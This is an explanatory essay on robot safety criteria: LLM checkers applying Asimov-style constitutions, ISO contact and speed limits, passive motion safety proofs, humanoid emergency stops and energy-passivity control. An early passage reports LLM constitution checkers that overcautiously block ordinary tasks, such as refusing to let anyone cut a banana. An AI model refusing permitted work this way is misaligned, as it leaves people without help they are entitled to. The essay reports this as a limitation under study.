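### Does a vague rule count as formalised if a model can read it?

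If a designer fixes the model, the prompt and the settings, the constitution check returns a verdict for any scene and instruction, and in that sense it is a safety criterion. But the criterion is the whole system, not just Asimov's text. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini reached different verdicts with the same laws, and changing the rest of the prompt altered how many dangerous driving commands the checker caught. A company that updated its model could therefore change what counts as "harm" without changing the laws.

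The adversary test roughly measures how far a rule's wording determines the result. A fully formal rule would give the same result whatever its reader thought was good. Gemini's score fell by 20 points with the Three Laws and by 6.8 points with the best generated constitution. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a rule against leaving a fenced area, which a model can apply without judging right and wrong. By this measure, formalisation is a matter of degree, and the Three Laws are only partly formalised.

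Specific rules have their own cost. One generated rule told the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision, which might suit a hospital but would stop most deliveries. In another demonstration, the checker refused to let anyone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a model needs common sense to interpret any constitution and that no list will cover every case. (Pérez-Acle proved a related limit for rulebooks that certify programs.)

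A language model can apply the laws sensibly in most ordinary situations, which weakens the complaint that they are too vague to use. But vagueness is not their only fault. When a robot can save only one of two people, it cannot obey the First Law's ban on allowing harm through inaction, however well it interprets the laws.

A designer can combine a model's judgement with a formal rule. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), a vision-language model looks at the scene and writes short conditions such as ON(floor) or NEAR(desk). The robot's perception system turns these into regions of space, and its controller keeps the robot within the safe ones. People can read the conditions, and engineers can check whether the controller enforces them. The model still has to choose the right conditions. If it marked the area near an open stairwell as forbidden, the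 rule would protect the robot from falling but could also keep it from reaching a person there.

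## Is a robot safe if it stops in time or strikes only gently?

A language model that applies the First Law has to decide for itself what counts as an injury. Engineers who design robots to work near people avoid this problem by using measurable quantities. Some limit how hard a robot may hit a person, while others require the robot to be at rest by the time anything touches it.

### Crash tests for the First Law

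Sami Haddadin's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Safe Robots: Approaching Asimov's 1st Law* (2011), described robots that had become capable enough to share people's living space to some extent. Haddadin and his colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) had already used "Approaching Asimov's 1st Law" as the title for two sets of crash tests, which DLR's *Safe Robots* (2007) describes.

In the first set, the researchers drove a lightweight robot arm into a crash-test dummy at a test centre run by the German automobile club. The results indicated a very low risk of injury. The arm then struck people on the head, chest, shoulder and abdomen at up to 2.5 m/s, which confirmed the result.

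In the second set, robots weighing between 15 and 2,500 kg hit a mechanical model of a human head. The researchers measured the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which comes from car safety. If ā is the head's average acceleration between times t₁ and t₂, as a multiple of the acceleration due to gravity, then

HIC = max (t₂ − t₁) × ā^2.5,

where the maximum is over every choice of t₁ and t₂. For the same change in speed, a jolt that lasts half as long scores 2.8 times as high.

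Beyond a certain mass, heavier robots did no more damage during the impact itself, and only speed mattered. Even the heaviest robot stayed below the criterion's threshold for danger, because robots usually move much more slowly than cars in crash tests.

A First Law based on this criterion would therefore have classed a 2.5-tonne machine as safe. DLR concluded that the criterion does not suit robots, because it covers only the moment of impact. A heavy robot needs a long distance to brake and can crush a person against a wall before it stops. A trapped head hardly accelerates, so its HIC stays low however hard the robot presses.

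Even a light robot can be dangerous to someone who cannot move away. In another DLR test, the lightweight arm pressed on a clamped head while changing from an "elbow up" to an "elbow down" posture. In theory, the arm can exert enough force during this movement to break bones. Software reduced the danger by using the arm's joint sensors to estimate outside forces. When the software detects a collision, the arm can stop or go slack, supporting only its own weight.

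Whether an impact causes injury also depends on how sharp the tool is. Haddadin, Parusel and colleagues, in *Safe Acting and Manipulation in Human Environments*, list cuts alongside blunt impacts and clamping. They identify the type of impact before they choose a measure of injury, estimate the harm, work out how the robot's properties affect it and test countermeasures. Zanella and colleagues illustrate why the type matters with a needle and a foam ball that deliver the same energy. The needle causes sharp pain because it concentrates the energy on a tiny area, while the ball causes little or none.

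### From pain to a speed limit

Current limits on contact are based on a simple model, which Zanella and colleagues derive in their January 2026 review. The model treats the robot as a mass m_R, the body part it hits as a mass m_H, and the flesh between them as a spring with stiffness k. Both masses are "effective" masses, meaning the mass that resists a push in the direction of the impact. The standards body ISO uses 2 kg for a forearm, which is more than the forearm weighs, because part of the upper arm moves with it. For a thigh it uses 75 kg, the weight of a whole body, because a standing person's leg cannot recoil freely.

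The speed limit follows in four steps:

1. The robot meets the person at a relative speed v, and the spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed. The force is greatest at that moment.
2. The energy stored in the spring is then ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).
3. A spring under a force F stores F²/(2k).
4. Setting these equal, with F at the permitted force F_max, gives the highest permitted speed: v_max = F_max / √(kμ).

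Whether the two masses then bounce apart makes no difference, because the peak force has already passed.

The model also explains the crash tests. When the robot is much heavier than the head, μ is almost equal to the mass of the head, so making the robot heavier barely increases the peak force. If the head has an effective mass of 4.5 kg and the robot's effective mass is its full mass, a 2,500 kg robot produces a peak force only 14% higher than a 15 kg robot at the same speed. A trapped head cannot recoil, so μ becomes the mass of the robot, and the heavier robot's peak force is 13 times that of the lighter one.

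The permitted forces come mainly from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. ISO allows at least twice as much force for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the face, skull and forehead. These limits are stricter than a ban on injury, because pain from pressure normally starts before any injury.

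ISO also limits pressure, so the permitted force is the permitted pressure multiplied by the area of contact. Halving the area therefore halves the permitted speed, which is close to zero for the point of a knife.

Suppose the 20 kg delivery robot hits a standing person's lower leg, which has an effective mass of 75 kg. The assumed stiffness is k = 60,000 N/m, and the assumed force limits are 260 N for a brief impact and 130 N for sustained pressure.

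| | μ | Permitted force | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leg can recoil | 15.8 kg | 260 N | 0.27 m/s |
| The leg is trapped against a wall | 20 kg | 130 N | 0.12 m/s |

At 1 m/s, the robot is far too fast in both cases. Since v is the relative speed, the limit also applies when the robot is parked and the person walks into it. The person near the open stairwell, walking at 1.2 m/s, would be moving at more than four times the limit. The robot would need padding soft enough to compress by about 8 cm to block her path within the limit.

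### What the standards require and where they fall short

ISO published its contact limits in 2016 as a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. The specification describes four ways for people and robots to work together: the robot stops when someone is near, a person guides it by hand, it keeps its distance, or it limits its power and force. Only the last covers collisions between a moving robot and a person.

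In 2025, ISO revised its standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2. According to Zanella and colleagues, the new edition includes the contact limits unchanged in an annex but no longer treats a robot as collaborative in itself. Instead, engineers must design, verify and validate each application. Haddadin's results support this change, since an arm that is harmless with an empty hand may be dangerous when it holds a blade.

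Zanella and colleagues' most serious criticism is that the specification lowers the permitted force for sustained contact with a trapped body, but still calculates the permitted speed as if the body could recoil. For a 20 kg robot and a 2 kg forearm, the resulting speed limit is 3.3 times what the formula for a trapped arm would give.

They also criticise the specification's estimate of the robot's effective mass, which adds its load to half the mass of its moving parts. The true effective mass depends on the robot's posture and the direction of the impact. The estimate is often too cautious, but in some postures it is too low, so the robot may move too fast.

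To measure the effect of these choices, Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a common research arm, the Franka Emika Panda, in many postures. Some of the average limits, in metres per second, are:

| Part of the body | Brief impact, true effective mass | Brief impact, ISO's estimate of mass | Body may be trapped, ISO's estimate of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
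| Chest | 1.55 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Hands and fingers | 2.21 | 1.99 | 0.31 |

A robot that cannot tell which part of the body it might hit has to use the limit for the face. If it also cannot rule out trapping someone, it must take at least 10 seconds to move one metre. Zanella and colleagues therefore recommend better perception, so that the robot slows down only when it needs to. Safety then depends on the perception system, because a robot that mistakes a face for a hand could strike the face at many times the permitted speed.

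The limits rest on sparse pain data, which ISO expects to revise. The formula covers single collisions but not prolonged contact, such as when a person and a robot carry something together. It also covers only harm from touching the robot, so the robot that leaves oil on the highway would comply with it, and so would one that did nothing while the person fell down the stairwell.

### When a collision becomes inevitable

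A stricter aim is to avoid collisions altogether. Fraichard (2014), in *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?*, examines whether a self-driving vehicle could guarantee this. He assumes its hardware, software and perception work perfectly, so only its decisions can be at fault.

A car travelling at high speed a few metres from a wall can no longer avoid hitting it. Fraichard calls this an inevitable collision state. A state s is one if, for every trajectory π the robot could follow, π(s, t) is in collision at some present or future time t.

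His main example is a robot inside a rubbish compactor. Suppose one plate is 4 m away and approaching at 0.5 m/s, so it will arrive in 8 seconds. The nearest exit is 3 m to the side and the robot's top speed is 1 m/s, so the robot needs 3 seconds to get out and must start within 5 seconds. If it also takes a second to decide, it must look at least 4 seconds ahead, or it will notice the danger too late.

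Fraichard draws four rules from such cases:

1. A robot has limited time to decide.
2. It must reason about the future.
3. It must look far enough ahead.
4. It must consider all obstacles together.

The last rule matters because a robot may be able to dodge either of two plates alone but not both. He suggests that merging the second and fourth rules might leave "the three laws of motion safety". Unlike Asimov's laws, these laws are not ranked, and a robot that breaks any of them is likely to collide with something.

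Following these rules would guarantee safety only if the robot knew the future. Without that knowledge, it could assume that obstacles will follow their predicted paths, but the guarantee fails if a prediction is wrong. It could allow for every movement obstacles might make, but the area they could reach keeps growing until it covers the whole workspace, and then every state counts as an inevitable collision state. Or it could use probabilities, which can reduce the risk of a collision but cannot rule one out.

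### Stopping before contact

Fraichard's answer is "better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". Passive motion safety guarantees only that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. To achieve this, the robot stays out of "braking inevitable collision states", in which it will hit something before it stops, however it brakes. Braking takes a limited time, so the robot can allow for every possible movement of the obstacles during that time without having to treat the whole workspace as forbidden. If everything that moves follows the same rule, there are no collisions.

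In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Stefan Mitsch and three colleagues turned passive motion safety into a distance that a robot can check. Let v be the robot's speed, V the highest speed of any obstacle, A the robot's maximum acceleration, b the braking it can rely on, and ε the longest time between its decisions. The robot may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance from the nearest obstacle is greater than

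D = v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)).

Otherwise it brakes or, if it has already stopped, stays where it is. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far an obstacle could approach while the robot brakes. The third allows for the robot accelerating for the whole interval ε before it can react.

For the delivery robot, v is 1 m/s and V is the person's walking speed of 1.2 m/s. If A = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, then

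D = 0.25 + 0.60 + 0.34 = 1.19 m.

Mitsch and colleagues proved that this distance is sufficient by showing that, while the robot is moving, its distance from every obstacle always exceeds v²/(2b) + Vv/b. They showed that no permitted decision, followed by up to ε seconds of motion, can break this condition, and they checked the proof with a theorem prover. Their model describes motion with differential equations, so the proof covers every position and speed, whereas some of the model checking of Winfield's consequence engine covered only the squares of a grid.

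The paper's example distances for moving obstacles repeat the figures for stationary ones, so a designer should calculate D from the formula. With v, V, A and b all equal to 1 and ε = 0.05, the paper lists 0.61 m instead of the formula's 1.70 m.

The proof also applies only if real conditions match the model, so it does not cover a robot with worn brakes or a runner faster than V. Mitsch and colleagues therefore describe a monitor that compares sensor readings with the model while the robot is operating, and stops the robot if they don't match.

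#### Leaving other people room to stop

A robot that meets this condition can still stop in a dangerous place, such as just round a corner from someone who is running. Passive friendly motion safety is a stronger guarantee that also leaves the other party enough room to avoid the collision. If other people take up to τ seconds to react and can slow down at a rate of at least b₀, the robot must add

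V²/(2b₀) + τV

to its distance. For a person who is walking at 1.2 m/s, reacts in 0.5 seconds and slows at 2 m/s², this is 0.36 + 0.60 = 0.96 m, which brings the total to 2.15 m.

The proof shows that the person can stop in time, not that she will. Fraichard points out that the guarantee assumes other people can perceive the robot and do not want to hit it.

### What a stopped robot can still do

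Someone can still run into a stationary robot. Zanella and colleagues ask what a robot could do to remain safe then, and regard this as partly a philosophical question. A robot can satisfy either the contact limits or passive motion safety without satisfying the other. The parked delivery robot has passive motion safety even when a person walks into it at 1.2 m/s, although the collision exceeds the contact limit. If the robot instead creeps forward at 0.1 m/s and brushes against her leg, it stays within the contact limit but does not have passive motion safety.

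A stopped robot can also block an escape. Suppose a person is in Fraichard's compactor and the robot has parked in the only exit. The robot is at rest, so it has passive motion safety. It may also have the friendly version, because the person has room to stop before walking into it. But if she stops, the plates crush her. Both guarantees cover only collisions with the robot, whereas a measure such as empowerment would also reflect the loss of her exit.

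Neither guarantee requires the robot to rescue anyone, and the friendly version can prevent a rescue. Suppose the delivery robot is to block the walker's path 1 m before the edge of the stairwell, a point she will reach in 1.67 seconds. Passive motion safety requires the robot to be at rest there before she arrives. The friendly version requires it to be at rest while she is still 0.96 m away, which leaves only 0.87 seconds. Under the friendly version, a robot that needs one second to get there would therefore have to let her walk on.

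Mitsch and colleagues also proved a result that more closely resembles a duty to rescue, because it has a deadline. A robot that starts from rest, with a clear path, will have stopped at its destination within T seconds if

T > V_g/A + d/V_g + V_g/b + ε,

where d is the distance to the edge of the target area and V_g is the robot's permitted speed as it approaches. The target area must also be large enough for the robot to stop inside it. With d = 1 m, V_g = 1 m/s and the other values as before, the right-hand side is 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.6 seconds. The person reaches the drop in 2.5. The robot might arrive sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

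### Humanoids fall when the power is cut

Passive motion safety assumes that a robot is harmless once it has stopped. A walking humanoid, unlike a factory arm, is not fail-passive, so an emergency stop that cuts its power is dangerous because the robot can fall. A 35 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops half a metre as it falls releases about 170 joules, 17 times the energy of the delivery robot at 1 m/s. Energy passivity would not prevent the fall, because it needs no motor.

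*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, an August 2026 paper by four Siemens researchers, calls this the "fail-passive gap". A humanoid's safe state is to stand still and keep its balance, which requires power and working software.

The researchers built a test cell for a Unitree G1 humanoid, which picked up a small cube, carried it and put it down in a 3 by 1.5 m space. A conveyor enclosed most of the space, and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything crossing it, guarded the open side. If someone broke the beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop and stay standing.

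They compared this with a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine, in which two monitored switches cut the power. The whole reference system has about 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, good enough for the highest safety rating in the relevant standard. The humanoid has no such switches and relies on a wireless link, an onboard computer with no safety rating and the manufacturer's balancing software. Nobody has established how often that combination fails, so engineers cannot calculate a failure rate for the whole system.

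The researchers then tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the controller. They interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. These results are encouraging but statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. The researchers left false alarms, lost data packets and stopping distances at different speeds for a follow-up study.

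The stopping time determines how far the light curtain must be from the danger. The usual formula is

S = K × T + C,

where K is a walking person's speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 m/s, T is the total stopping time, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach in before the curtain detects them. The paper gives a worst-case T of 1.1 seconds, of which the robot's own stopping movement takes up to 1.0. That makes K × T 1.76 m, already more than the 1.5 m width of the cell.

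The worst-case stopping time should probably be longer than 1.1 seconds. That figure appears to include the measured wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds, rather than the 192 milliseconds the system allows before it treats the connection as lost. The slowest stop in the trials took 1.3 seconds, which would make K × T 2.08 m. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, which adds to the distance.

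Braking harder would not necessarily make a humanoid safer, because an abrupt halt can tip it over. A humanoid with one foot in the air generally has to finish its step before it can stand still, so how quickly it can brake depends on where it is in its stride. The distance formula that Mitsch and colleagues proved assumes a fixed minimum braking rate b. An engineer would have to base b on the humanoid's slowest stop, and would still need to account for a fall after the robot had stopped.

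Three of the four Siemens researchers have also worked with others to train a neural network that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop without falling, so that the robot can begin to stop before it is too late. The Siemens researchers expect this to reduce the risk. But the network outputs a level of confidence learned from data, whereas certification requires evidence of how often the system will fail.

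## Is a robot safe if it cannot generate energy of its own?

To apply a contact limit or a braking distance, an engineer needs figures for a particular body part or obstacle. Energy passivity concerns only the energy that a robot exchanges with whatever it touches, so an engineer can prove it without those figures or a model of the robot's surroundings. *Safe, Passive Control for Mechanical Systems with Application to Physical Human-Robot Interactions* (Shaw Cortez, Verginis and Dimarogonas, 2020) observes that many methods for controlling robots near people share the philosophy that "passivity implies safety", but does not accept it.

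### What passivity requires

Let H(t) be the energy stored in the robot at time t. Let F be the force that something outside applies to the robot, and v the velocity of the point where it pushes. The power flowing into the robot is then Fv. The robot is passive if, for every possible force and every time t,

H(t) − H(0) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ F(s) v(s) ds.

The stored energy H rises by no more than the energy supplied, so nobody can draw more energy out of the robot than its initial value H(0) plus whatever they have put in. H is usually the physical energy, but the definition allows any non-negative function of the robot's state.

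The standard example is a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with a damper of strength b that resists motion. Let x be the distance the spring is stretched.

1. Newton's second law gives m dv/dt = F − kx − bv.
2. The stored energy is H = ½mv² + ½kx².
3. Its rate of change is dH/dt = v(m dv/dt) + kxv.
4. Substituting step 1 makes the two spring terms cancel, which leaves dH/dt = Fv − bv².
5. Since bv² is never negative, dH/dt ≤ Fv. Adding this up over time gives the inequality.

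Folkertsma and Stramigioli (2017) simulate this mass-spring-damper system with no outside force in *Energy in Robotics*. The mass is 1 kg, and the spring initially stores 0.5 J. The energy passes back and forth between the spring and the mass while the damper gradually turns it into heat.

A robot with a motor can be passive too. Its controller can make the motor imitate a spring and a damper, with the force

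−K(x − x₀) − bv,

where K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and x₀ is the point to which it is anchored. The motor runs on a battery, but a person who pushes the arm gets back no more than she put in, plus any energy that was in the imaginary spring at the start. This holds only while x₀ stays fixed. If the program moves x₀ to lead the arm along a path, it stretches the imaginary spring and so adds energy from the battery. Folkertsma and Stramigioli warn that such a controller looks passive but in general is not.

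### Why engineers want robots to be passive

When a robot touches something, the two push on each other with equal and opposite forces, and the surfaces in contact move at the same velocity. If power Fv flows into the robot, −Fv flows into the other object. If both are passive, with stored energies H₁ and H₂, then

dH₁/dt + dH₂/dt ≤ Fv − Fv = 0.

When a passive robot touches a passive object, their total energy cannot grow, so the contact cannot set off ever larger movements. If a third object pushes on the pair, the total rises by at most the energy that object supplies. The pair is therefore also passive, and an engineer can keep attaching passive parts without repeating the analysis.

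Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *Converse passivity theorems*, prove that the reverse also holds: a connected pair is passive only if each part is. The energy supplied to the pair from outside equals the sum of what the two parts receive, because the exchanges between them cancel. If that sum is never negative for any inputs, setting one part's input to zero shows that the other part is passive.

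A further theorem supplies the main argument for making robots passive. For any robot that is not passive, there is some passive environment that will make it unstable. Folkertsma and Stramigioli prove this by constructing the environment:

1. If the robot is not passive, some pattern of pushes draws unlimited energy out of it.
2. Take a store of energy, such as a flywheel, and connect it to the robot through a gear whose ratio can vary. An ideal gear neither creates nor loses energy, so the flywheel and gear are passive.
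3. Vary the ratio so that the force on the robot follows the pattern in step 1. The flywheel must start with enough energy to cover any periods when the robot is taking energy in.
4. The robot responds as in step 1, and the flywheel gains energy without limit.

The first step moves a little too fast. If a robot is not passive, then for any amount of energy there is a pattern of pushes that draws out more, but the proof assumes that a single pattern will do for every amount. Khong and van der Schaft take a different route, for systems whose behaviour does not change over time and whose response stays in proportion to the push. They find that the robot needs slightly more than passivity. Starting with no stored energy, it must satisfy

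∫Fv dt ≥ ε∫v² dt

for some ε above zero. The mass on a spring satisfies this with ε = b, so in mechanical terms the robot needs at least a little damping. Colgate and Hogan had proved a version for simple linear systems in 1988.

A robot must therefore be passive to remain stable against every passive object, but it is less clear whether a designer should want that stability. Folkertsma and Stramigioli concede that the environment in their proof might never occur in practice. In *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022) point out that the requirement takes no account of the robot's task, and that some tasks, such as walking, need a continuous supply of energy.

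People are not passive, because their muscles generate energy. Groothuis, Folkertsma and Stramigioli (2018) note in *A General Approach to Achieving Stability and Safe Behavior* that a robot in contact with an active environment needs enough damping to absorb the energy the environment generates. The theorem therefore applies more directly to a robot leaning on a table than to one shaking someone's hand.

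The theorem is also about stability rather than safety. Passivity is not necessary for safety, although Kurtz, Wensing and Lin (2021) write in *Control Barrier Functions for Singularity Avoidance in Passivity-Based Manipulator Control* that engineers often treat it as a necessary condition. A battery-powered toy car is not passive, since its wheels could wind up a spring for as long as the battery lasts. But if it weighs 200 g and moves at 0.1 m/s, it has a thousandth of a joule of kinetic energy and is unlikely to hurt anyone.

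### How sampling and delay add energy

A controller that is passive in theory can stop being passive when it runs on a computer. The computer reads the arm's position every T seconds and holds the force constant between readings. Suppose the controller imitates a spring of stiffness K. A person pushes the arm a distance L from the anchor, then lets it push her hand back, both at a steady speed v.

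On the way out, the force lags behind that of a real spring, so she puts in too little energy. On the way back, the force is out of date in the other direction, and the arm returns too much. Adding up the intervals gives a surplus of

K × L × v × T.

With K = 1,000 N/m, L = 0.1 m, v = 0.5 m/s and T = 0.01 s, the surplus is 0.5 J per round trip. A real spring would store 5 J and return no more than that. If the command also arrives after a delay δ, the arm gains roughly another 2KLvδ, or about 2 J when δ is 20 milliseconds. Repeated trips can build up a vibration.

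Friction in the joints can absorb the surplus energy. A damper of strength b removes 2bLv over the round trip, which is enough to offset the energy added by sampling if b ≥ KT/2. In the example, this minimum is 5 N·s/m, and the delay raises it to about 25 N·s/m. A stiffer imaginary spring or a slower computer needs more friction.

A lost connection is another danger. Groothuis and colleagues explain that passivity is no longer guaranteed if new torque commands fail to reach a motor. For example, a motor that keeps applying the last commanded force of 20 N adds 20 J of energy for every metre it moves.

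### Energy tanks and budgets

An energy tank is a record, kept in software, of how much energy the controller may still put into the robot. Folkertsma and Stramigioli describe a version that works as follows:

1. The designer fills the tank with an energy budget, such as 5 J.
2. The computer holds the motor's torque τ constant between two readings of its angle, q₀ and q₁. The motor has then delivered exactly τ(q₁ − q₀) of energy.
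3. The computer subtracts this amount from the tank. If the motor was braking, the amount is negative and the tank refills.
4. While the tank contains energy, the controller's commands pass through unchanged.
5. When the tank is empty, the computer blocks any command that would add energy, by setting the force or the speed to zero. It still lets the motor brake.

The motor can never deliver more than the budget plus what it has taken back, even if the controller is a neural network that nobody understands. The second step also solves the sampling problem, because the computer subtracts from the tank the energy the motor actually delivered, including any surplus. In a simulation, a motor lifted a 1 kg mass by half a metre while the computer took 50, 10 or 5 readings a second. The movement became less accurate at the slower rates, but the energy measurement remained exact. A coarse angle sensor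 does introduce an error that can accumulate.

Folkertsma and Stramigioli also built the lifting machine. They gave the motor a constant command to lift the 1 kg mass and a budget of 5 J, enough to raise it 0.51 m without friction. Friction in the gearbox used some of the energy, so the mass stopped slightly lower, and the motor held it there. When someone pulled it down by hand, the tank refilled and the motor lifted it again until the energy ran out.

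The energy tank works best close to the motor. *Safety and Guaranteed Stability Through Embedded Energy-Aware Actuators* (2018) describes motors that measure the energy they deliver, and reports that the robot stays passive even if it loses all communication. Groothuis and colleagues likewise divide the robot's energy budget among its motors. A motor stuck on a command of 20 N with 10 J left can push for only half a metre.

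Califano and colleagues write the tank as an equation. If T is the energy in the tank and w is the force that the controller requests, then

dT/dt = −wv.

The robot's energy changes at a rate of wv plus the power supplied from outside, minus the power lost to friction. Adding the two equations cancels wv, so the total energy of the robot and tank rises only if an outside source supplies energy.

The method stops working when the tank is empty. Some engineers tried to avoid this by setting T = eˣ, where x is the tank's internal variable, since eˣ is never zero. Califano and colleagues show that this does not help. A constant force F on a mass m that starts at rest uses F²t²/(2m) of energy by time t, whatever formula represents the tank. With 1 J in the tank, a force of 1 N and a mass of 1 kg, the energy is gone after 1.4 seconds, when x reaches minus infinity.

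A budget can also stop a robot from doing its job. With a budget of 10 J and 5 N of rolling friction to overcome, the 20 kg delivery robot could travel at most 2 m before it would need more energy. A supervising program can top up the tank, but, as Califano and colleagues acknowledge, "this is where passivity breaks down". If the program does so whenever the tank runs low, the total energy the robot can use is unlimited again.

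### Does passivity imply safety?

The passivity inequality limits how much the stored energy can rise, but not the initial amount. If the 20 kg delivery robot coasts at 1 m/s with its motor off, it carries ½ × 20 × 1² = 10 J. At 2 m/s it carries 40 J. The same proof shows that it is passive in both cases. Under the contact limit for a standing person's lower leg, it could carry only about 0.7 J.

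The passivity proof also does not account for how concentrated the energy is, so it holds whether the robot carries a pad or a blade. Suppose a passive arm imitates a soft spring of 200 N/m and someone pushes it 10 cm from its anchor. It stores 1 J and presses back with 20 N. The pressure is 1 N/cm² through a pad with an area of 20 cm², but 2,000 N/cm² through a blade that touches the skin over 1 mm². Zanella and colleagues associate pressures above 1,000 N/cm² with the sharp pain of a needle.

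A robot's safety also depends on how fast it releases energy. Zanella and colleagues say it is a common misconception that passivity is equivalent to safety, because a passive system can store a lot of energy and release it in a short burst. This risk is easy to overlook when a robot has an energy tank. With 10,000 J in its tank, the delivery robot would be formally passive under any controller, yet it could reach 32 m/s. Zanella and colleagues describe such a tank as little more than a trick for proving passivity.

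A proof of passivity may concern a quantity other than the robot's physical energy. In the controller that Kurtz and colleagues describe, H measures the gap between the arm's actual motion and its intended motion. If a 20 kg mass follows its intended path exactly at 2 m/s, H is zero although the mass has 40 J of kinetic energy. The proof shows that the gap cannot grow without a push from outside. This is useful for control but does not limit the force of a collision. Anyone who claims that a robot is passive should therefore specify which energy they mean.

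Califano and colleagues also reject the weaker claim that passivity is necessary for safety. Critics and advocates of passivity largely agree on this point. Stefano Stramigioli, a leading advocate of passive robots, co-wrote both the paper by Califano and colleagues and the review by Zanella and colleagues.

### Limits on energy and power

One remedy is to put less energy in the tank than a collision could safely transfer to a person. By the earlier figures, the flesh of the lower leg can safely absorb 260²/(2 × 60,000) = 0.56 J. Starting from rest with this much energy, the delivery robot could never drive itself faster than 0.24 m/s, but 5 N of friction would use up the energy within 11 cm. A tank with enough energy to get the tray across the room would therefore hold enough for a dangerous collision.

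Zanella and colleagues survey several attempts to escape this dilemma:

- Some controllers return energy lost to friction to the tank, so the robot can keep working. The initial level then no longer caps the total, and the designer has to allow for the robot's normal energy of motion and the energy in its imaginary springs.
- Another controller adjusts the robot's commands according to the energy left in the tank. If a person pushes the robot, it diverts that energy into the tank so that the push does not take the robot over the limit.
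- In another study, a learning program learned to complete its task while staying below an energy limit, which applied during training as well as afterwards.

Some of these limits treat every body part as trapped, which slows the robot for no benefit when the person is free to recoil.

Other designers add a software "valve" that limits power, the rate at which energy leaves the tank, to deal with sudden bursts. Groothuis and colleagues favour limits on both the amount and the rate of energy transfer, based on measures of head injury. The two limits are hard to combine, however. Zanella and colleagues describe one recent tank that can strictly enforce a limit on either energy or power at any given moment, but not both.

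### Limits on speed and region

Shaw Cortez and colleagues add limits on where a robot may go and how fast. They describe the permitted region with a function c that is positive inside it, zero at its edge and negative outside. They then define

h = κc − (kinetic energy),

where κ is a constant that the designer chooses. The robot is in its safe set as long as h ≥ 0, which means that its kinetic energy may be at most κc. It therefore has to slow down as it approaches the edge.

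For example, suppose the delivery robot must stay in a strip and may travel at up to 0.25 m/s in the middle. Let c = 1 − (x/L)², where x is the robot's distance from the middle and L is the distance from the middle to the edge. Its speed limit is 0.25 × √c m/s. The limit is 0.22 m/s halfway to the edge and 0.11 m/s nine-tenths of the way.

The controller works in three zones:

1. Well inside the safe set, it passes on the commands of any other controller unchanged.
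2. Near the boundary, it blends these commands with a restoring force.
3. At the boundary and beyond, it applies only the restoring force, which pushes the robot back like a spring.

For the trolley, the restoring force is κ times the slope of c. With this force and friction b, the rate of change of h is bv², which is never negative, so h cannot fall below zero if nobody pushes the robot. If somebody pushes it out of the safe set, the robot behaves passively and returns. Inside the safe set, the other controller need not be passive, so the limits on speed and region provide the protection there.

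Shaw Cortez and colleagues tested this on an arm with six joints. They first commanded it to follow a path that left the permitted region while a person stood nearby, outside the region. The arm stayed inside, although h dipped briefly below zero at about 45 seconds, which they attribute to noise and sampling. In the second test, a person pushed the arm out of the region, and it pushed back gently. The arm also resisted when the person then tried to move it too fast within the region.

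These demonstrations used one arm and include no success rate or collision measurements. The method also relies on the designer to choose either a region with no people in it or a speed that would not harm anyone there. If a person walks into the region, c does not change unless another system detects her and redraws the boundary. The limits also do not address the danger from the blade, which can cut someone even when the arm moves slowly.

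### A controller that is passive only when feasible

Adding constraints creates a further problem, because a controller may have to stop being passive to satisfy them. Kurtz and colleagues explain that earlier methods guaranteed passivity only while no constraint was affecting the robot's movement. Their controller stays passive by changing the intended path. If the arm is heading for a posture in which it could no longer move in some direction, the controller shifts the target to avoid that posture. They tested this in simulation, for one kind of constraint, and assumed that the motors could supply any torque.

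In *Constrained Passive Interaction Control*, Zhang, Li and Figueroa (2024) instead hold that a robot among people should be passive "only when feasible", and they suggest that this could be seen as a realisation of Asimov's Third Law.

Their controller first calculates a passive force. The robot moves as if it were rolling down an imaginary slope towards its goal, and damping resists any sideways motion. Because the slope depends on the robot's position and not on time, the robot can travel to its goal without the energy that a moving anchor would add. The controller then looks for the motor torques that come closest to this force while satisfying four constraints:

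| Constraint | Type |
|---|---|
| Keep each joint within its range | Hard |
| Do not let the arm hit itself | Hard |
| Do not let the arm hit anything else | Soft |
| Avoid postures that restrict its movement | Soft |

The controller may never break a hard constraint, but it may break a soft one and incur a penalty. If every constraint were hard, they could conflict and leave the controller with no solution, much as the First Law can rule out every action. If the passive force satisfies all four constraints, the robot applies it and is passive. Otherwise, the robot departs from passivity as far as the constraints require.

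The comparison with the Third Law is apt in one respect, because the robot protects itself by no longer yielding when someone pushes it towards a posture that would damage it. However, Asimov ranks the Third Law last, while this controller puts two kinds of self-protection first. If the arm had to hit either itself or a person, it would hit the person, because avoiding her is only a soft constraint. The First Law would require the arm to damage itself instead.

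The Second Law also outranks the Third. If a push counts as an order to move, Asimov's robot would have to obey a push that would damage it, unless obeying would harm someone. Zhang and colleagues' robot does not obey such a push. Their abstract says the robot is guaranteed to avoid outside collisions, but the final version does not guarantee this because the constraint is soft.

The controller would come closer to Asimov's ordering if avoiding collisions with people were a hard constraint and avoiding collisions of the arm with itself were a soft one. The joint ranges would have to stay hard constraints, because no command can move a joint beyond its mechanical stop. The robot would also need to distinguish people from objects, which the present controller does not do.

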